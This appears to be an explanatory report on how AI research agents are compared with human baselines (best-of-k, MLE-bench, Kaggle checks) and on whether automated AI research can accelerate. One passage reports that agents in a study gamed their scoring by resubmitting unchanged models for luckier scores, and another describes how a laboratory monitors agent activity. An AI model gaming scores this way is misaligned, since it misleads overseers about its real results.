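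The comparison also depends on which tools the people may use. In *AppSci-Bench*, they could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. This comparison measures what a person adds to the model. It cannot show whether the model could replace someone who works without it, but few engineers now work that way, so the assisted person is probably the more useful baseline. *TasteVal* separates the person's contribution from the model's more sharply. Its experts could use AI to write code but not to design experiments or interpret results, because those are the skills the benchmark measures.

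### Copies of an agent and copies of a person

The main argument for comparing an agent's best of k with one human attempt is that agents, unlike people, can be copied. A company that needs a better model by Friday can start eight copies of an agent tonight, but hiring seven more engineers as good as its best one could take months. If the company's real alternative is one engineer, comparing the best of eight runs with one human attempt correctly describes its choice.

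The argument requires that the company can tell which of the eight results is best. On the kernel task it can, because it can time all eight kernels and so select on the score that matters. In the worked example it would actually get 60.6 points. On a prediction problem with little labelled data, it has only noisy validation scores and would get something closer to 52.4. If the validation scores carried no information, it would get 40, the average of a single run. Oracle selection gives 60.6 in all three cases.

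The main objection is that a person's single attempt already includes trial and selection. An expert with eight hours tries several approaches, drops the ones that fail and submits the best. Her attempt therefore corresponds to a whole agent run, and taking the best of eight runs gives only the agent a second round of selection.

A defender of best-of-k can reply that only agents can afford the second round, which is partly true. People also get a second round when an employer gives the same problem to several teams or a company runs a Kaggle competition, but their attempts are expensive. The 75 competitions in MLE-bench offered an average of about $26,000 in prizes, and the entrants' unpaid time was probably worth far more.

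Copies of one agent also tend to fail on the same tasks because they share the same training, which is why pass@k levels off. Different people know different things, so the best of several may succeed on a task that the typical one wouldn't know how to start. The worked example doesn't show this difference because it gives both sides the same spread on one task.

Comparing 60.6 with 50 is therefore fair for a buyer who can measure results reliably and whose alternative is one person. But it is poor evidence that the agent is the better engineer, because the same agent loses by ten points whether both sides get one attempt or four. To support the claim that the agent is better, an evaluator needs to give both sides the same number of attempts and let the agent choose its own submission.

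### Kaggle leaderboards as a human baseline

MLE-bench compares an agent with hundreds or thousands of human teams. Each team appears once on the private leaderboard, but its score comes from a long search. Chan and colleagues point out that entrants often have weeks or months. With five scored uploads a day, a team in a three-month competition can see up to 450 public scores, while an agent in MLE-bench sees none. Entrants can also work in teams and use their own hardware in addition to the free graphics card that Kaggle provides.

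These differences favour the people, but the agent has newer tools, and its language model may have memorised the winning solutions. Chan and colleagues tested for memorisation in 2024 by rewriting all 75 task descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. It also did no better on competitions whose web pages and discussions it seemed familiar with. They don't guarantee the same for later models, and they note that an early GPT-4 model could reproduce several rows of the dataset from one well-known Kaggle competition.

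Nobody knows how these advantages combine, and they probably vary from task to task. The entrants' extra months are a large advantage when the best approach is still the one that won in 2018. But if a newer pretrained model solves most of the problem, the agent can outscore the old winners within hours without being a better engineer.

The field also includes many casual entrants, so the median Kaggle entry is a weaker standard than the median professional. How much weaker depends on the competition. Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat the human median in half of 16 competitions with tabular data. Chan and colleagues estimate that the models available at the time would have beaten the median in only about 10% of the MLE-bench competitions, and conclude that their selection is harder.

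Jiang and colleagues also included a person who used ChatGPT, whose entries beat 41% of Kaggle participants on average, compared with 51% for AIDE. The person stopped instructing ChatGPT once it produced a valid submission, while AIDE kept improving its program after the first one that worked. The ten-point difference therefore reflects AIDE's additional work as well as its skill.

Best-of-k has a large effect on a comparison with a leaderboard. Suppose that an agent's runs are like entries drawn at random from a field of 1,000 or more teams, where the top 10% receive medals. A single run wins a medal 10% of the time, but at least one of eight runs does so 57% of the time, even though the agent is no better than the typical entrant. No team on the leaderboard had the advantage of entering eight times, though each had many chances to improve its one entry.

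A competition in which people and agents solve the same new tasks avoids the problem of old tools. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranks several AI systems among 29 competition teams, whose work it describes as human-AI collaboration. GPT-4o scored at or below the median team in every subject area. Systems that could write and run code did better but remained well below the top teams in every area. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

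### Checking the medals on real Kaggle

The medals in MLE-bench are estimates, because its test sets often differ from Kaggle's. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate these estimates are. Kaggle still accepts late entries for some old competitions and scores them on the original hidden data. The study used 15 such competitions from MLE-bench Lite, each with less than one gigabyte of data, and ran six combinations of agent and model once on each.

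They report medal rates of 13% to 27% on the MLE-bench test sets and 7% to 13% on real Kaggle. The table converts these rates to medal counts, assuming they cover all 15 competitions. The last column counts competitions in which the agent won a medal under both systems.

| Agent and model | MLE-bench | Real Kaggle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
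| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

The agents won half as many medals on real Kaggle. One possible reason is that a test set cut from the training data resembles it closely, while Kaggle's hidden test data may come from a later period or a different source. An agent's program would then be less accurate on the real test, whereas the human entrants' scores already reflected this drop.

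The last column suggests a problem beyond leniency. Agents won a medal on MLE-bench in only three of the nine cases where they won one on real Kaggle. If MLE-bench were only more lenient, they would have won one in almost all nine. This mismatch is what one would expect if many of their scores were close to a medal boundary.

The sample is small, and the six agents attempted the same competitions, so one unusual test set could affect several agents' results. Kulibaba and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults in MLE-bench because they were proposing their own benchmark, though they left their own agent out of this comparison. The earlier check by Chan and colleagues used sample submissions and gold-medal submissions. A typical agent's program scores between the two, where a small change in score can decide a medal.

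If the gap is real, oracle selection on MLE-bench is more misleading, because the luck that helped the winning run would not carry over to Kaggle's own test data.

Kulibaba and colleagues then added 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, in which the human entrants had nearly the same tools as the agents. No agent won a medal in any of them. Their own system, KompeteAI, beat 14% of the human entrants in these competitions and 47.6% in the older ones. But they chose competitions with large prizes and strong participation, so the human entrants were probably stronger too, and we can't tell from the drop how much of the agents' advantage in the older competitions came from newer tools or remembered solutions. All runs lasted at most six hours and mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's agents win far more medals on MLE-bench, and a similar test with them would show whether their medal counts in recent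 Kaggle competitions have risen as fast.

### Agents against ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people at devising training methods that reduce undesirable behaviour in a small open language model without making it less capable. The comparison covered ten kinds of behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method, they trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the results. The agents' search produced about 150 scored methods on average.

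The human participants were 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had all published on at least one of the ten behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas for training methods, covering seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours.

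The score favours whoever can iterate. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then take the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 40%, and a method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's capabilities scored above zero. An agent whose first method scores zero finds out within the hour and can fix the weak benchmark, but the researchers never learned that their methods had a weak benchmark.

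The deception figures in Anthropic's summary of the study show how much the choice of human result matters. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, more than four times the 20% that six researchers averaged. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. If that means 20% in relative terms, the best human idea closed about 70% of the gap, and the other five closed only about 10% on average. Even the comparison with the best human proposal sets about 150 scored attempts by the agents against six by the researchers, who got no feedback.

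Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not iterate. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the maximum of about 150 noisy scores. This bias would be about 2.6 standard errors if all the methods were equally good, and it should be smaller here because the methods differed in quality. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded them, and only one had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

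The agents' advantage over the untrained model is better established. For all ten behaviours, their top method also reduced the behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. That result doesn't depend on the human baseline and is a good reason to believe the methods work.

The agents had a clear cost advantage in this study. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200. The comparison is closer on elapsed time. The agents needed 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, or 8.6 on the four behaviours where a valid human idea scored above zero, which is about one working day. If those are clock hours, the five agents worked 32 to 43 hours in total. Chen and colleagues caution that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with stronger incentives and more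 time.

A second experiment compared human and agent ideas more fairly. Chen and colleagues launched 30 new agent runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups used the same kind of search and reached similar scores. A starting idea seems to matter little once an agent can test and revise it many times, which suggests that much of the gap between humans and agents in the first experiment came from the humans' lack of feedback. The comparison cannot show that the human ideas were worthless, because all the agents began by reading the same literature survey, which may have contained similar ideas.

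## What do these scores imply for automated research at scale?

A company that trains AI models needs one good recipe for its next model, so the average quality of the recipes it tries hardly matters. Suppose an agent finds a useful improvement to a training program in one attempt out of 200. Its average result looks very poor, but a laboratory that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. By this argument, we should judge a laboratory that can run thousands of agents by its best result.

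The argument depends on four conditions. The laboratory must have a cheap, quick and trustworthy score to recognise the successful attempt. The attempts must differ from one another. The laboratory must have enough compute to run them all. An improvement that works in a small experiment must also work in the full-sized model. The table applies three of these conditions to five kinds of work. It leaves out variety among attempts, which depends more on the agents than on the task.

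| Work | Cheap, quick, trustworthy score? | Compute for many attempts? | Does the winner carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a GPU kernel faster | Yes, a timer settles it | Yes | Yes, on the same hardware |
| Speeding up a small training run | Mostly, with some noise from random seeds | Yes | Uncertain for larger models |
| Kaggle-like prediction | Depends on the amount of labelled data | Usually | Yes, if new data resemble the old |
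| One large training run | Trustworthy, but slow and expensive | No | It is already full size |
| An open research question | No | Usually | Depends on the finding |

### A score that is cheap, quick and trustworthy

Kernel speed fits the argument best, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the possible gains from such work can be small. If a kernel already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, more attempts can at most double its speed.

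Brilliantov and colleagues also ran agents in a single long session on NatureBench, a benchmark outside Kaggle. The agents beat the published scientific result on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2 (95% interval 15.0 to 27.5) and 26.7% with Kimi K3 (20.0 to 32.5). Agents can therefore sometimes improve on specialists' work when they have a score to aim at.

Those rates use oracle selection, so a scientist without the test answers would probably succeed less often. People had also already chosen each task's question, its metric and the result to beat.

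Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

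One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a tabular-data model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

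The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the data and experiments were poorly justified and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent working on data tables tried a few signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The best of 1,000 such papers might be good, but someone would have to find it. Suppose 5% of an agent's papers are good and a laboratory has it write 100. An expert who needs two days per paper would take 200 working days to read them all. An automatic reviewer would be faster, but if it approved every good paper and 5% of the bad ones, about half of the ten it approved would be bad.

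The AI reviewers in the study show how hard it is to build a good filter. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in up to fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues. But it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that they firmly rejected. Because both papers were bad, the researchers could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything. An outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

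Ordinary peer review of agents' papers does not solve the problem. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

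The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and each reviewer had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews, and the logs where they could, so that others can judge. Slightly harsh reviewing would not explain grades this low, but two questions are too few to give a success rate for AI research in general.

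### Attempts that differ from one another

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first two had spent less than half of theirs after six. Otherwise it failed in much the same way, with experiments too small to settle the question and no new contribution. It did use real shifted data, which the first agent had mostly avoided.

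The agents' early ideas were reasonable, and the authors said they resembled their own first approaches. But the agents struggled when those ideas did badly in small tests. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both Claude agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When reviews were bad, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. If many copies of an agent retreated in the same way, they would produce many cautious papers.

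Under the formula for linked attempts, the best of 1,000 attempts leads the average by only 1.02 standard deviations when any two have a correlation of 0.9. That is about the same lead as the best of four independent attempts.

Trammell (2026) makes the same point about future agents in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

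### Compute to run the attempts

Running many attempts is practical only if each one uses little compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can evaluate about 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. Running eight GPUs in parallel allows roughly eight times as many. A company that can afford only one final training run has k = 1 at that scale, so it has to make its choices using smaller experiments.

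Those experiments already use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. More agents would compete for the other 90%, and running the agents also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

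Some work also cannot run in parallel. If a project needs three rounds of two-day training runs and each round depends on the previous result, it takes at least six days. With a thousand more GPUs, the laboratory could run more such sequences at once, but each would still take six days. Trammell calls this serial depth and notes that only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten it.

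### A winner that works on larger models

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which nine Claude agents far outscored two people, used small open models. Anthropic then applied the winning method to its production model Claude Sonnet and found no statistically significant improvement, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by The Decoder. The method may still have produced a small gain on Sonnet, but not one close to the gain on the small models.

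Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 recipes on a small model and picks the best for a large one. The value of that search depends on how strongly results on the two models are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the chosen recipe is on average 2.9 standard deviations better than a typical one on the large model. If it is 0.3, the chosen recipe is only 0.97 standard deviations better, which the laboratory could match by testing three or four recipes directly on the large model.

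Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that scale matters in AI training. A study they cite, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the scale of the largest models. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute than the laboratory has.

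Another explanation Cunningham and colleagues consider is that companies kept buying more compute, so they had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. Agents working under a fixed budget might find such methods. The pattern in past research may therefore reflect what researchers looked for rather than what is possible.

### Counting parallel researchers

Economists describe the diminishing returns to parallel research with an exponent, λ (lambda). N researchers working at the same time make progress N^λ times as fast as one researcher. A hundredfold increase in researchers therefore speeds up progress a hundredfold if λ = 1, tenfold if λ = 0.5, and about fourfold if λ = 0.3.

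Best-of-k illustrates how small λ can be. If all the researchers attempt the same step and the laboratory keeps the best attempt, going from 10 researchers to 1,000 raises that attempt's lead over an average one from 1.54 to 3.24 standard deviations. This is a factor of 2.1, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.16. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the lead by only 1.35. Researchers who divide a problem into different parts can do much better, so λ depends partly on how well a laboratory splits up the work.

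λ is hard to estimate from history. In the growth model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, new improvements per year depend on the number of researchers L and the current quality of the algorithms A:

new improvements = L^λ × A^(1−β)

β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is L^λ / A^β. If that rate is steady, A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort, which includes compute and people, and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. That makes λ/β about 1 but doesn't determine λ, since λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 both fit.

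These two possibilities have very different consequences for automation. If the number of researchers jumps a hundredfold and then stays constant, and nothing else limits progress, the algorithms become ten times better in about 30 days when λ and β are both 1, and in about 144 days when both are 0.5. At the old pace, this would take 2.1 years. Cunningham and colleagues need only the ratio between λ and β for their main calculation and do not assign a value to λ.

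Trammell objects to using any constant λ for a very large N, because it implies that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test the changes in sequence. He proposes that a field's tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers it can use at any time. If that limit were 1,000, a laboratory with 30,000 agents would get no more from them than from 1,000.

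The consequences depend on how fast that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for its timing is incomplete. He says how fast the ceiling rises "has barely been studied".

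An experiment by METR on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, provides some evidence. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues report that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but improvement roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run and shows the effect of spending more on one agent, not of running more agents in parallel, so it cannot separate the effect of crowding from that of running out of easy ideas. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would separate the two better.

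### Whether compute limits an acceleration

If a laboratory gets a hundred times as much research labour from agents but no more compute for experiments, how much faster its research goes depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two are like left and right shoes, so more of one alone is useless. As σ grows, each can more easily replace the other.

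Let a be labour's share of research spending and x the factor by which labour increases. A standard formula gives research effort, relative to its starting value, as

R = (a × x^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes x^a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay. The table uses a = 1/3 and x = 100.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Research effort after a hundredfold increase in labour |
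|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times |
| Unlimited | 34 times |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 50%. At σ = 1 there is no such limit, but the fixed compute has the same effect as a λ of one third.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this substitutability from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive, so none of the rows in the table can be ruled out yet. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

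Some people argue that compute will limit progress, because experiments take up a large share of research spending and evidence suggests that new algorithms work best in larger training runs. Others expect software alone to accelerate progress. They argue that better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and that those researchers then improve the algorithms again.

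Compute can also grow. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, slower feedback loop that could relieve the shortage, though they note that obstacles such as a lack of money or power and local opposition to data centres could stop it.

### Is research already speeding itself up?

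Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The return to research is the ratio of growth rates from the Jones model, about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and index scores. The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

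Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that increase, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

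They warn that four times is probably an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' labour is also only part of research, so research as a whole gains less than the engineers do.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Other estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that an acceleration has started. Recent models have also probably helped more per point than earlier ones, which the average over 16 points doesn't show.

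The index points and medals in this report may also measure the wrong ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising a program against a test, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Agents could speed up algorithm design for a while without improving at less measurable work. Progress could also stall within algorithm design. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of resources, and agents can improve only one. Cutting that step's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55. Eliminating the step reduces the total to 50, so the gain can never exceed a factor of two.

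### Agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for its own research are the best public information about agents working at this scale, although the company measured itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages and a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

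The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. A person may still have to choose the task, check the result and decide what to do next. Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If λ were 0.5 and nothing else limited them, 30,000 agents would contribute about 173 times as much as one agent.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that human checking of code had already become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If people's checks take up a fifth of a project's time, the project can go at most five times faster, even if agents do everything else instantly.

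Anthropic's safety monitoring shows a similar imbalance. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and only about 50 of these reach a person. Those checks look for dangerous behaviour rather than good research, but a laboratory that wanted people to choose the best result from 30,000 agents would face the same shortage of reviewers.

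Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own staff. The evaluators could usefully publish how many attempts the agents make for each result the company adopts, and how many adopted results still help in a full-sized model.
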